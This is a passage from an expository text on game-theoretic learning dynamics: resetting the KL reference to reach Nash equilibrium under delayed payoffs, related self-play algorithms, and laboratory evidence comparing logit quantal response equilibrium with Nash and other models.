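Here the lag comes from the way agents learn about payoffs. A revising agent observes only the payoff of its current strategy and shares it with its population, which updates a common estimate p_i for that strategy. In a large population, the estimates follow

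dp_i/dt = κ(F_i(x) − p_i),

where κ sets the speed of updating and equals 1 in the simulations. The estimates are smoothed versions of the true payoffs and trail behind them. With η = 0.1 the logit rule again oscillates. With η = 0.6 it settles, at about (0.34, 0.45, 0.21), where rock is more than five times as common as at the Nash equilibrium.

### Settling and resetting

A Nash equilibrium in which every strategy is in use is also a KL-regularised equilibrium if θ equals it. Nobody knows the Nash equilibrium in advance, but a population can look for a suitable θ in stages:

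1. Choose a fixed η large enough for play to settle despite the late payoffs, and any θ with positive entries.
2. Let agents revise by the KL-regularised best response until the state is close to the KL-regularised equilibrium for the current θ.
3. Set θ to the current state and return to step 2.

The penalty holds the population near θ, so the population stops before it reaches the Nash equilibrium. Moving θ to the current state removes the pull back toward the old θ. The remaining payoff differences can then move the population further, until the penalty for leaving the new θ balances them.

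In the two-road game, let η be 25 minutes and θ the even split. The logit equilibrium puts 57.1% of drivers on road A, and the share would stay there if the reference were fixed. Successive resets of the reference raise the share to 62.1%, 65.6%, 68.0% and 69.8%. At the end of the tenth stage it is 73.7%, close to the Nash share of 75%.

If play settles fully at each stage, the state x^(k) at the end of stage k is the KL response to its own payoffs with x^(k−1) as the reference. Substituting one stage into the next gives

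x_i^(k) proportional to θ_i exp([F_i(x^(1)) + … + F_i(x^(k))]/η),

where θ is the original reference. This is also the response to the average payoff over the k stages with a regularisation strength of η/k. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the accumulated payoffs, while the response to a new payoff signal always has the moderate slope that goes with η. Late signals cause oscillation because agents react too strongly to them, so this separation is what resolves the dilemma.

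The formula also shows that, in any game, if the references converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, at the limit, some strategy i earned more than a strategy j that is in use. After some stage, every reset would multiply x_i/x_j by at least some fixed factor above one. The ratio would then grow without limit, which is impossible because x_j has a positive limit. To prove that the references converge, Park and Leonard assume that the game is contractive.

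### Why the reference approaches Nash equilibrium

No population can wait until play has settled completely, so Park and Leonard use a rule that tolerates some error. Let x be the current state and θ the current reference. The agents may reset θ to x once

(z − x)·(F(x) − η∇D(x||θ)) ≤ (η/2) D(x||θ) for every state z,

where ∇D(x||θ) is the vector with entries ln(x_i/θ_i), so the second bracket holds the virtual payoffs. The left-hand side is the most that any distribution z could gain in virtual payoff, and it is zero at the KL-regularised equilibrium. The rule allows a rough settlement when x has moved far from θ and demands a precise one when it has barely moved.

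Agents see the delayed payoffs p instead of F(x), so they cannot check this condition directly. They use p and add an allowance for the error. The allowance is proportional to the longest possible delay and to how fast the population has recently been moving. It shrinks to zero as play settles, so the agents can eventually reset unless θ is already a Nash equilibrium.

The central inequality is that, for every Nash equilibrium x*, each reset from θ to x satisfies

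D(x*||x) ≤ D(x*||θ) − ½ D(x||θ).

To prove it, take z = x* in the reset rule:

(x* − x)·F(x) − η Σ_i (x*_i − x_i) ln(x_i/θ_i) ≤ (η/2) D(x||θ).

The first term is never negative. Because the game is contractive, (x* − x)·F(x) is at least (x* − x)·F(x*), which is at least zero because x* is a Nash equilibrium. Dropping the term therefore preserves the inequality, and dividing by η leaves

−Σ_i x*_i ln(x_i/θ_i) + Σ_i x_i ln(x_i/θ_i) ≤ ½ D(x||θ).

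The second sum is D(x||θ). The first equals D(x*||θ) − D(x*||x), since the terms in ln x*_i cancel. Hence

D(x*||x) − D(x*||θ) + D(x||θ) ≤ ½ D(x||θ),

and rearranging gives the result. If play settled fully, the right-hand side of the reset rule would be zero and the factor ½ would disappear. The inequality would then match the one that picks out the Nash equilibrium closest to θ in a contractive game.

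The divergence D(x*||θ) cannot fall below zero, so the moves D(x||θ) sum to at most twice its initial value. The moves must therefore shrink to zero, and so must the possible gain in virtual payoff. For a strategy whose share stays away from zero, ln(x_i/θ_i) also tends to zero, so its virtual payoff approaches its ordinary payoff. All strategies in use at any limit θ̄ of the references therefore earn the same payoff.

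The last step is to show that no strategy whose share has shrunk to zero would earn more than the others. For this, Park and Leonard assume either that some Nash equilibrium uses every strategy or that the game is strictly contractive.

If the game has an interior Nash equilibrium x*, no share θ_i can go to zero, because D(x*||θ) would then grow without limit, whereas it never increases. All strategies are therefore in use at θ̄ and earn the same payoff, so θ̄ is a Nash equilibrium.

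In a strictly contractive game, x* may leave some strategies unused. For the same reason as before, θ̄ must still use every strategy that x* uses, so x* earns no more than θ̄ does at the payoffs F(θ̄). This means (x* − θ̄)·F(θ̄) ≤ 0. Since x* is a Nash equilibrium, (x* − θ̄)·F(x*) ≥ 0, and subtracting gives

(x* − θ̄)·(F(x*) − F(θ̄)) ≥ 0.

Strict contractiveness allows this only if θ̄ = x*. The last step of the proof shows that the state also approaches the Nash equilibria between resets, because players have almost nothing to gain at the start of each late stage.

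### How large η must be

The inequality holds for any positive η, but it is useful only if play settles within each stage. When players respond to current payoffs, play in a contractive game settles at every η, because a shift in the population never raises the relative payoffs of the strategies that are gaining users. When payoffs are delayed, they change in response to an earlier shift, and this change and the current shift can reinforce each other.

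Let B be the largest factor by which the derivative matrix DF can lengthen a vector. With a constant delay d, the harmful term at time t is at most B‖v(t)‖‖v(t − d)‖, which is at most (B/2)(‖v(t)‖² + ‖v(t − d)‖²). Summed over time, ‖v(t)‖² and ‖v(t − d)‖² have the same total, apart from a finite amount from the start. The harmful term therefore adds up to at most B times the accumulated ‖v‖², plus a finite amount, and the penalty can offset at least η times the accumulated ‖v‖².

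Park and Leonard's condition for a constant delay is accordingly η > B. If the delay varies and can shorten at a rate of up to s, the condition is

η > B(2 + s)/2.

The length of the delay does not appear in it, although a longer delay makes each stage take longer. For smoothed payoffs, they assume a contractive game with F(x) = Wx + b and require

η > ¼‖W − Wᵀ‖,

where the norm is again the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens a vector. If W is symmetric, as it is when two strategies always affect each other's payoffs equally, any positive η will do.

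In the two-road game B is 20, so the condition for a constant delay is η > 20 minutes, which the example with η = 25 satisfies. This condition is stricter than necessary. Half of each threshold is enough, because the penalty absorbs at least 2η‖v‖², as in the uniqueness argument. For the two roads that is 10 minutes, close to the 9.35 minutes required for very long delays.

The simulations use values of η just above the published thresholds of about 4.19 for the congestion game and 0.56 for Rock-Paper-Scissors. With resets and η = 4.5, the congestion game converges to its Nash equilibrium despite the delay. The two groups' average payoffs then add up to −2.44, the best attainable total, compared with about −2.62 at the logit equilibrium for the same η. With resets and η = 0.6, Rock-Paper-Scissors also converges to the Nash equilibrium, where neither population's best strategy earns more than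 zero, whereas at the logit equilibrium the best strategy earns about 0.15.

Park and Leonard also simulate both games with 1,000 agents in each population, who revise their strategies at random times. All agents must reset θ at the same time, but they may not want to reveal their population's state or payoffs to the others. Each agent therefore checks the reset condition for its own population and tells its neighbours in a communication network only when the condition began to hold. In the simulations, any two agents are linked with probability 0.1, and linked agents exchange messages every 0.1 time units. The shares approach the Nash equilibrium as they do in the infinite population, but fluctuate near it because agents still choose at random.

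A smaller η makes convergence faster as long as it stays above the threshold, because a weaker penalty lets the population move further in each stage. This also happened in the simulations of both games. Near the Nash equilibrium of the two-road game, one stage multiplies the remaining error by 1/(1 + 7.5/η), which is 0.77 for η = 25 and 0.57 for η = 10. Agents who do not know B have to estimate it, and a generous safety margin makes learning slow.

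### Resets in matching pennies

The game of matching pennies with unequal stakes shows how the method works when the path to equilibrium is not direct. Its Nash equilibrium has shares of 0.5 on U and 0.2 on L. If p′ and q′ are the current reference shares on U and L, the next pair (p, q) solves

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p′/(1 − p′)) + (5q − 1)/η,
ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q′/(1 − q′)) + (1 − 2p)/η.

The proof does not apply directly because the game is not contractive as it stands, but it is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which Column's payoffs are 2.5 times as large. Column's choices stay the same if its penalty is also multiplied by 2.5, so the central inequality holds for the weighted divergence D(p*||p) + 2.5 D(q*||q), where each D compares the two shares in one population. The table uses η = 0.5, starts from even splits and lets play settle fully before each reset.

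| Resets | Share on U | Share on L | Weighted divergence from Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 0.719 | 0.294 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.176 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.150 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.209 | 0.001 |

The references spiral towards (0.5, 0.2). The share on U starts at its Nash value and immediately moves away from it, but the weighted divergence falls at every reset. In this game it falls by exactly the weighted divergence between the old and new references, because the rescaled game is zero-sum and its Nash equilibrium is interior. At the first reset, it falls from 0.482 to 0.164, and the weighted divergence between the old and new references is 0.318.

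Near the equilibrium, each reset shortens the distance to it by about 38%, and the path circles it once in about seven resets. With η = 0.1, each reset would shorten the distance by 84%, and with η = 2, by only 5%.

### Lowering η over time

An alternative is to keep θ fixed and lower η. If agents see current payoffs, this works in every contractive game, because the regularised equilibria converge to a Nash equilibrium as η goes to zero. With delayed payoffs, however, lowering η too far can make the population oscillate. In the two-road game with a one-day delay, oscillation would start once η fell below 3.9 minutes, so the population could settle no closer to the Nash share of 75% than 67.8%.

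Many learning algorithms adjust strategies in small steps and slow down as the KL penalty weakens, whereas the logit dynamic converges in contractive games at a rate that does not depend on η. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off for learners who observe only the outcomes of their own play, in which a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but shifts the equilibrium.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on Leduc poker, a small card game used for testing. The first approach lowered η from 1 to various targets. The total amount that the players could gain by switching to best responses was smallest, at 0.10, with a target of 0.05, and with lower targets the algorithm could diverge. The second approach kept η fixed and updated the reference every 75,000 steps. It converged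 even for very large η, so it was less sensitive to the choice of η.

If a game has several Nash equilibria, the original reference affects which one the population reaches under either approach. In the road network with two bridges and two tunnels, the delays add up along a route, so resetting the reference and lowering η both preserve the ratio (x_ac x_bd)/(x_ad x_bc) and lead to the same equilibrium.

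In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) tested this kind of selection in five small zero-sum games whose Nash equilibria are all known, including a simplified poker. Starting the reference at a chosen equilibrium and then updating it as usual led to that equilibrium, with an average error of 0.007 in the equilibrium's coordinate. The outcome depended on the starting reference, not the starting strategy. In one game, though, choosing an equilibrium near the edge of the set of equilibria led to a different one.

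### Resetting θ continuously

If frequent resets remove the pull backwards, one might go further and set θ equal to the current state at every moment. Park and Leonard note that their rule then becomes the imitative logit rule, in which a revising agent chooses strategy i with probability proportional to x_i exp(F_i(x)/η). An agent can follow this rule by looking at what others do and favouring popular strategies as well as profitable ones. The population moves according to

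dx_i/dt = x_i [exp(F_i(x)/η)/Σ_j x_j exp(F_j(x)/η) − 1].

The imitation process is at rest whenever all strategies in use earn the same payoff, even if an unused strategy would earn more. In the two-road game, this happens when everyone takes road B. The trip takes 40 minutes and road A would take 10, but there is nobody on road A to imitate. If a few drivers start on road A, the population moves away from this state and reaches the Nash equilibrium. In a finite population, however, a strategy that loses its last user never returns.

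Periodic resets carry the same risk if a strategy's share is exactly zero at a reset, because θ then gives that strategy no weight. Between resets, agents can still return to a strategy that has lost all its users.

Continuous resetting also removes the damping that makes play settle. A penalty with θ fixed during a stage pulls the population back as it moves away, which stops it from circling, but this pull disappears when θ = x. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, play that starts near the Nash equilibrium circles it under the imitative logit rule, and to a first approximation the circles neither grow nor shrink, whatever η is. Resetting θ only after play has settled makes play in the same game spiral inward.

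Delays are also harder to handle. In the two-road game under the imitative logit rule, a small deviation u from the Nash shares follows du(t)/dt = −(7.5/η)u(t − d), so it dies out only if η exceeds about 4.8d minutes, where d is the delay in days. With periodic resets, one value of η is enough for any constant delay.

The reference can also move continuously behind the current state. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) pulls each player's strategy towards the running average of that player's past strategies. At any rest point with all strategies in use, the current strategy equals its average, so the pull vanishes and the point is a Nash equilibrium. The convergence proof covers only starting points near an interior equilibrium. In larger games with a strong pull, the strategy and its average can come together too early, and learning stalls before reaching the equilibrium.

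Savcı also compared the running average with periodic resets in games played by neural networks. A reference that resets every K steps has an average age of K/2 but a maximum age of K, and an old reference can return play to a poor strategy. When both references had the same average age, this happened in 10 of 40 runs with periodic resets and in none of 40 with the running average. Over the full range of settings, the two methods failed about equally often, so the running average's advantage depends on the choice of K.

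### The same device in zero-sum game algorithms

Researchers who train programs to play two-player zero-sum games had been moving the reference for the same reason, since programs that learn by playing against themselves tend to cycle. Perolat and colleagues subtract η ln(π/μ) from a player's reward, where π is the probability of the chosen action and μ its reference probability, and add the corresponding term for the opponent, which keeps the game zero-sum. Play then converges to the regularised equilibrium, which becomes the next reference, and the divergence from any Nash equilibrium falls by at least the size of each move. They proved convergence for games whose Nash equilibria are all interior and conjectured it for the rest. The method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, is the basis of DeepNash, which reached human-expert level at the board game Stratego in *Mastering the Game of Stratego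 with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), adds a second penalty for moving far from the current strategy. With a fixed reference it converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium. In experiments on small games, it approached Nash equilibrium when the reference trailed behind the current strategy or the penalty shrank over time. According to *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), Regularized Nash Dynamics provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý run Regularized Nash Dynamics inside a learned model of the game, which reduces the number of real games needed early in training. *Test-time Reinforcement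 Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that the convergence guarantees for moving the reference or lowering η now also cover players who choose their probabilities separately at each decision point, as programs for large games do.

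## Which equilibrium describes people's play in experiments

Subjects in laboratory games seldom play a Nash equilibrium exactly, and a logit equilibrium usually fits their choices better. But the logit equilibrium has a free parameter, η, and experimenters normally choose its value after seeing the data. How strongly the better fit supports the logit equilibrium depends on how they estimate η and on whether an estimate from one game also fits choices in another.

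### Estimating η from choices

Suppose that n_i of the N people in a population choose strategy i, and let x(η) be the logit equilibrium for η. If people choose independently, the logarithm of the probability of their choices is

ln L(η) = Σ_i n_i ln x_i(η).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the η that makes this number largest. With f_i = n_i/N for the observed shares,

ln L(η) = −N[H(f) + D(f||x(η))],

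so the estimate picks the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence D(f||x(η)). With several populations, one adds up their log-likelihoods.

When a Nash equilibrium leaves strategy i unused (x_i = 0), the data have zero probability under the model if even one person chooses that strategy. A logit equilibrium avoids this problem because it gives every strategy positive probability.

Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, compares two ways of calculating the estimate. The traditional method finds the equilibrium for each η along the principal branch and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. He warns against finding the equilibria by applying the choice rule repeatedly. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, this can fail for the same reason that a population overshoots when everyone replies at once.

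The payoff method, which Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed in 2005, computes each strategy's payoff from the observed share of people choosing each strategy. It then fits the logit rule to choices as if every person faced a single decision with those payoffs. This is much faster in large games because it doesn't require calculating an equilibrium.

To see how reliable the estimates are, Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays with a true precision, 1/η, of 1.5. The traditional estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. The payoff method averaged 1.35 and gave the lower estimate in 86 of the 100 samples. It is probably biased downward because noise in the observed shares obscures the link between payoffs and choices. With either method, 50 plays give little information about η.

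### Matching pennies with unequal stakes in the laboratory

In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit equilibrium to several older experiments. In one of them, Jack Ochs used the matching pennies game with unequal stakes from the earlier comparison, in which Row gets 4 at (U, L) and 1 at (D, R). He paid the two roles at different exchange rates, so that the largest prize was worth about 1.1 cents to both, in 1982 money. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays U 50% of the time and Column plays L 20% of the time. The table shows the observed shares and Turocy's replication of the fits, with η in cents.

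| Rounds | Observed U | Logit U | Nash U | Observed L | Logit L | Nash L | Estimated η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 50% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 20% | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 50% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 50% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 50% | 28.5% | 20.0% | 20% | close to 0 |

In the first three blocks, the logit equilibrium is within two percentage points of the observed share on L, while the Nash equilibrium is off by 10 to 19 points. The logit equilibrium also correctly predicts that more than half of Row players choose U. In the third block, it matches the shares on U and L almost exactly with one parameter.

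Experience seems to reduce η, but not steadily. The estimate rises between the first and second blocks, halves in the third, and falls to almost zero in the last, which covers only four rounds. Taken at face value, the last estimate means that play had reached the Nash equilibrium. For the same rounds, however, the payoff method estimates a precision of zero, which means that people chose at random.

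Neither estimate fits the observed play, because players in both roles chose the lower-paying strategy more often. At the observed shares, U paid Row about 0.32 cents and D paid 0.20, yet fewer than half of Row players chose U. L paid Column about 0.61 cents and R paid 0.51, yet fewer than three in ten Column players chose L. The payoff method therefore returns the lowest precision it allows, and the traditional method returns the nearest point on the principal branch, which is the branch's Nash end.

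The sample in the last block is also small. Turocy could not reproduce the published log-likelihood of −1,747 for the first block. He calculated −2,796 assuming 2,048 choices per role, whereas the published figure would fit about 1,280. At that rate, the last block has about 320 choices per role. These choices were not independent, because a small group of people made them by playing repeatedly.

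McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted a single η to each of two zero-sum games. In Barry O'Neill's game, which has four strategies per player, they estimated a precision of about 1.3, or η ≈ 0.8 cents. In Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's game, which has five, they estimated a precision of about 0.25, or η ≈ 4 cents. Winning paid 9 cents more than losing in O'Neill's game and 11 cents more in the other, so the stakes do not explain the fivefold difference in η.

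### Payoff changes that leave a Nash prediction alone

In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, a player's choice probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs, not the player's own. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) tested this with pairs of games that people played only once. In the matching pennies games, 50 students were randomly assigned to Row or Column. Each player got 80 or 40 cents, depending on whether the choices matched, but Row's payoff at (Top, Left) changed from 80 cents in one version to 320 in another and 44 in a third.

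Nash equilibrium predicts a 50% share on Top in every version. The logit column in the table uses η = 15 cents for all three games, close to the single value that best fits them jointly.

| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Observed Top | Logit Top | Nash Top | Observed Left | Logit Left | Nash Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 78% | 50% | 16% | 18% | 12.5% |
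| 44 cents | 8% | 35% | 50% | 80% | 69% | 91% |

The Nash prediction for Top holds only in the symmetric game. Almost all Row players chose Top when it offered the larger prize and avoided it when it offered the smaller one. Logit equilibrium predicts both shifts in the right direction, but at only about half their observed size. For Column, Nash does about as well as logit.

A second pair of games shows an even larger failure of Nash equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the person who claimed more pays R to the one who claimed less. If the other person claims more than 180, it is best to claim one cent less than they do, so the only Nash equilibrium has both claiming 180, for any R above 1. With R = 180, about 80% of the 50 subjects claimed 180. With R = 5, about 80% claimed 300, the highest amount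 allowed.

The cost of mistakes explains this. If the other person claims 250 and R is 5, the best reply is 249, which earns 254. Claiming 300 earns 245, a loss of 9 cents, while claiming 200 earns 205, a loss of 49. When R is 180, claiming 300 costs 359 cents. With a small R, noisy players therefore tend to claim too much, and others who expect this have a reason to claim more as well. A small amount of noise can thus move the equilibrium to the opposite end of the range.

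The departure from Nash equilibrium does not disappear with practice. In an earlier experiment that Goeree and Holt cite, subjects played repeatedly with changing partners and claimed between 80 and 200 cents. The Nash prediction is a claim of 80 cents throughout.

| R (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim in the last three rounds | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

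In the last five rounds, the distribution of claims was close to a logit equilibrium. Haile and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of such fits, note that a single distribution of shocks explains the differences between these treatments.

The logit equilibrium was also closer than the Nash equilibrium to people's choices in two experiments by Russell Cooper and co-authors on games with two strategies. Goeree and colleagues apply the logit rule to both with η = 2.5. In a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, 20–25% of subjects cooperated in the later rounds. The logit equilibrium predicts 22% and the Nash equilibrium predicts none. In a battle of the sexes, where two people earn something only if they choose different actions and each prefers the same one, 37% chose the less attractive action. The logit equilibrium predicts 39% and the symmetric Nash equilibrium 25%. Goeree and colleagues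 caution that one should not generally expect a precision that works in one experiment to work in another with different people and payments.

### What a good fit can prove

Haile and colleagues proved that freely chosen payoff shocks can reproduce any behaviour. This holds even if every action's shock has the same distribution, provided that the shocks can be correlated. The last block of Ochs's experiment, where players in both roles favoured the worse strategy, illustrates this.

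At the observed shares, D paid Row 0.12 cents less than U, but 54.5% chose D. Suppose the shock to U's payoff is uniform between −0.22 and 0.22 cents, and the shock to D's payoff is 0.2 cents higher, minus 0.44 if the result exceeds 0.22. Both shocks are then uniform on the same range with mean zero. With probability 1 − 0.2/0.44, or about 54.5%, nothing is subtracted and D's shock is 0.2 cents higher than U's. This outweighs the 0.12-cent difference in payoffs, so Row chooses D. Otherwise D's shock is lower than U's, and Row chooses U.

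The same device with a range of 0.70 cents makes 71.5% of Column players choose R, although R pays 0.10 cents less than L. Each role's choices are optimal given its shocks and the other role's shares, so the observed state is a quantal response equilibrium. Since one can choose the shift and the range to fit any pair of shares, no data from this game could contradict the model.

The theorem shows that a fit in a single game, however many times people play it, is evidence only about the extra assumptions on the shocks. It does not show that QRE is wrong. Goeree and colleagues replied that researchers nearly always assume independent, identically distributed shocks, which rules out the constructions used in the theorem. Under that assumption, people are always more likely to choose an action with a higher expected payoff.

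Goeree and colleagues measure how much this rules out in another matching pennies game. Row gets 9 at (Up, Left), 1 at (Down, Right) and −1 otherwise, and Column gets 1 where the choices differ and −1 where they match. Up pays Row more than Down if Column plays Left more than one sixth of the time, and Left pays Column more than Right if Row plays Up less than half the time. If the better action is always the more likely one, at least half of Row must play Up, and between one sixth and one half of Column must play Left. That region covers 1/2 × 1/3, or one sixth, of all possible pairs of shares. If Row's payoff at (Up, Left) is 1 instead of 9, the region shrinks to the even split, and for any payoff above 1 it covers less than a quarter of the possible pairs.

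The four axioms of regular QRE imply the same restriction without any assumption about shocks. Haile and colleagues agree that independent, identically distributed shocks have testable consequences, but note that the strength of the test depends on the game.

Some games are weak tests of logit equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can produce any cooperation rate below one half. Haile and colleagues give a less obvious case, a zero-sum game with three strategies that McKelvey and Palfrey had fitted. One of Row's strategies can lose 15, depending on Column's action, so the model predicts that Row avoids it at all but the highest noise levels. That leaves only the split between the other two strategies to explain, and varying the noise level, the model's one free parameter, can produce almost any split in which the Nash strategy is more common.

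### One η for several games

Fitting QRE across games is a stronger test, because the same shock distribution must explain different choices. Haile and colleagues derive a condition that any QRE must satisfy if the shocks have the same distribution in two games. One calculates each strategy's payoff at the observed play, minus the average over strategies, and ranks the strategies by how much this relative payoff rose from the first game to the second. For any cutoff in the ranking, the combined share of the strategies above it must not fall. With two strategies, a strategy's share cannot fall when its payoff advantage rises.

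In Goeree and Holt's three matching pennies games, players in each role chose an action more often when its expected payoff advantage was larger, as quantal response equilibrium predicts if the response function is the same in every game. At the observed play, Top's share was 8%, 48% and 96% when its advantage over Bottom was −4.8, −1.6 and 11.2 cents, respectively. Left's share was 16%, 48% and 80% when its advantage over Right was −36.8, 1.6 and 33.6 cents.

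Logit QRE does not fit these games if both roles must have the same shock distribution. When the better action's expected payoff was 4.8 cents higher, 92% of Row players chose it, but when it was 36.8 cents higher, only 84% of Column players did. To fit each role's choices exactly with the logit rule, η would have to be between 2 and 4 cents for Row and between 22 and 24 cents for Column. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so it is hard to believe that Row players were so much more precise.

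A better explanation is that Row players did not know what Column would do. They played only once, so they could not have learned that only 16% of Column players would choose Left when the prize was 320 cents. Someone who expected an even split would have valued Top at 180 cents and Bottom at 60, a difference of 120 cents instead of the actual 11.2. The estimated η for Row then reflects mistaken beliefs more than precision.

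A single distribution of shocks has also failed to fit play in other experiments. Haile and colleagues cite a formal test that rejected it on auction data and a comparison across many games in which it predicted poorly. Several of the studies they review suggest that the noise needed to explain the data grows with the payoffs. Susan Laury and Holt found that choices were no less variable when they raised the stakes in individual decisions from several dollars to several hundred. Goeree and colleagues cite this result in favour of the power version of the Luce rule.

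Attitudes to risk can also appear as noise. In some matching pennies experiments, a QRE with independent, identical shocks fitted the data only after Goeree, Holt and Palfrey added a parameter for risk aversion. This makes the model less simple, but Turocy thinks estimating such parameters is the logit model's real strength, since the bias in η may matter less for that purpose.

### Limited reasoning and mistaken beliefs

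QRE keeps Nash equilibrium's demanding assumption that beliefs about other people's choices are correct on average. Liu and Maccheroni showed that reasoning alone need not produce such beliefs.

Level-k models drop the equilibrium assumption that players' beliefs match how others actually play. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In Goeree and Holt's game with the 320-cent prize, level-1 and level-2 Row players choose Top, since both expect Column to choose Left and Right equally often. A level-2 Column player expects Top and therefore chooses Right. A population of mostly low-level players would therefore often choose Top and Right, as the subjects did. The cognitive hierarchy model is similar, except that each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

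Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared these models with QRE on ten published data sets of two-player games. They estimated the parameters on one part of the data and scored the predictions on another, so that a model could not win merely by being flexible enough to fit anything. All the behavioural models predicted play better than Nash equilibrium did. The most accurate was quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994. Its players have a limited depth of reasoning and respond to payoffs with logit errors. It had the best or nearly the best score on every data set.

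Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that a model needs to include two separate facts about behaviour, that people make errors less often when the errors lose them more and that they reason only a few steps ahead. Their estimates for the cognitive hierarchy model support this. In that model players above level 0 make no errors, so it can account for mistakes only by assigning more people to level 0, where they choose at random. The estimated average number of reasoning steps was between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the 1.5 that the model's inventors recommend. With the model's Poisson distribution of levels, this would mean that more than half of people choose at random.

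The people in these data had not played the game before, which favours models of reasoning over models of equilibrium. The data show that QRE is not the best description of first attempts, but they don't test how well it describes play after people have had time to learn.

*S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) gives a sharper test by measuring beliefs directly. Subjects in a series of games reported both what they would choose and what they expected others to choose. In one game with three strategies, R, B and Y, choosing R earned 10 against R, 120 against B and 10 against Y. Choosing B earned 10, 100 and 240 against the same strategies, and choosing Y earned 10, 110 and 120. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose R, but just 7% of subjects did, while 71% chose B and 22% chose Y.

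The logit equilibrium fits the observed shares closely. At those shares, the payoffs were 88.1 for R, 124.5 for B and 105.2 for Y. The ratio of B to Y choices implies η ≈ 16.5 and the ratio of Y to R choices implies η ≈ 15, so a single value of η approximately fits both ratios.

In another game, no regular QRE can match what people did. The payoffs against R, B and Y were (100, 80, 10) for R, (100, 100, 20) for B and (80, 100, 40) for Y. Of the subjects, 88% chose B, and 6% each chose R and Y. If B were the most common choice in a regular QRE, Y would have a higher payoff than R, so more people would choose Y than R. B's payoff minus Y's is 20(r − y), where r and y are the shares choosing R and Y, so B would have a lower payoff than Y. Y would then be more common than B, which is a contradiction. At the observed shares, B and Y had the same payoff, 95.2, but B was nearly fifteen times as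 common.

The subjects' beliefs help explain this. On average, subjects expected 25% of others to play R, 52% B and 23% Y. B is the best reply to that expectation, but its advantage over Y is only 0.4 points, too small for a logit rule with a moderate η to produce 88% from the average belief. Beliefs must also have differed between subjects, with many expecting clearly more R than Y. In both games, subjects expected others' play to be more evenly spread than it was.

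Goeree and García-Pola reject the choice predictions of QRE and level-k in most of their games, and the belief predictions of both models in all of them. They propose S equilibrium, which predicts a set of choices and a set of beliefs instead of a single point for each. The option with the highest expected payoff must be the most common choice, and beliefs may be wrong as long as they make the same option best as the actual choices do. About 78% of the beliefs they measured meet that condition. The predicted choice sets cover 5% of all possible choice distributions and contain 58% of the data.

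S equilibrium modifies M equilibrium, an earlier concept from Goeree and Philippos Louis. M equilibrium requires choice probabilities to have the same order as expected payoffs, and beliefs to imply the same order of expected payoffs as actual choices do. Its sets contain the choices of every regular QRE, which makes them accurate but often large. S equilibrium has a parameter that controls the size of its sets.

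These results, from one of the economists who developed QRE, count against it as a complete account of how people play. But a set prediction that covers many possible shares is less useful than a logit equilibrium to a traffic planner who needs a single estimate of how many drivers will use a road after a toll.

### Populations that play for many rounds

One-shot games are a poor guide to a population that adjusts over time, because people who face the same choice repeatedly, such as drivers choosing between two roads every day, can learn from experience without a theory of what others think. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (2008), Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura tested twelve games, each with a single mixed Nash equilibrium, on 864 subjects who played for 200 rounds with changing opponents. Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium, QRE and three other concepts.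 In action-sampling equilibrium, players best-respond to a small sample of others' actions, much like Osawa's agents when η is close to zero. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare a few past payoffs from each strategy. In impulse balance equilibrium, they move towards the strategy that would have earned more, with losses counting double.

Selten and Chmura compared five concepts and ranked impulse balance first and QRE fourth, ahead only of Nash equilibrium. Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011 and found errors in the calculations. With the errors corrected, Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, and the other four performed about equally well. They also showed that impulse balance owed part of its success to the extra weight it puts on losses. When the other concepts included loss aversion too, they did better than impulse balance in some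 older experiments.

The corrected result is good evidence that people don't play exact Nash equilibrium, even after 200 rounds. It is weak evidence for logit choice in particular, because concepts that explain the deviations quite differently predict similar average play in games with two strategies.

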